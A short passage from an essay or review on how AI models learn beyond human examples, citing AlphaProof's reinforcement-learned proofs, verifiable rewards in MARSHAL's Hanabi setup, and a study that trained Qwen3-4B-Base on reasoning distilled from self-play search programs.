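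Their argument also supports outcome feedback more than competition. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. A program checked the proofs, so AlphaProof could learn from success and failure without an opponent. Verifiable rewards give language models the same kind of feedback, and in MARSHAL the shared score in Hanabi was enough to improve a model's reasoning.

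Imitation can also take a model beyond human examples if its teacher isn't human. Molfetta and colleagues trained separate search programs by self-play on board games and turned the records of their searches into written reasoning. They then trained a language model on this reasoning without having it play any games itself. Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate in games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%, and its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%.
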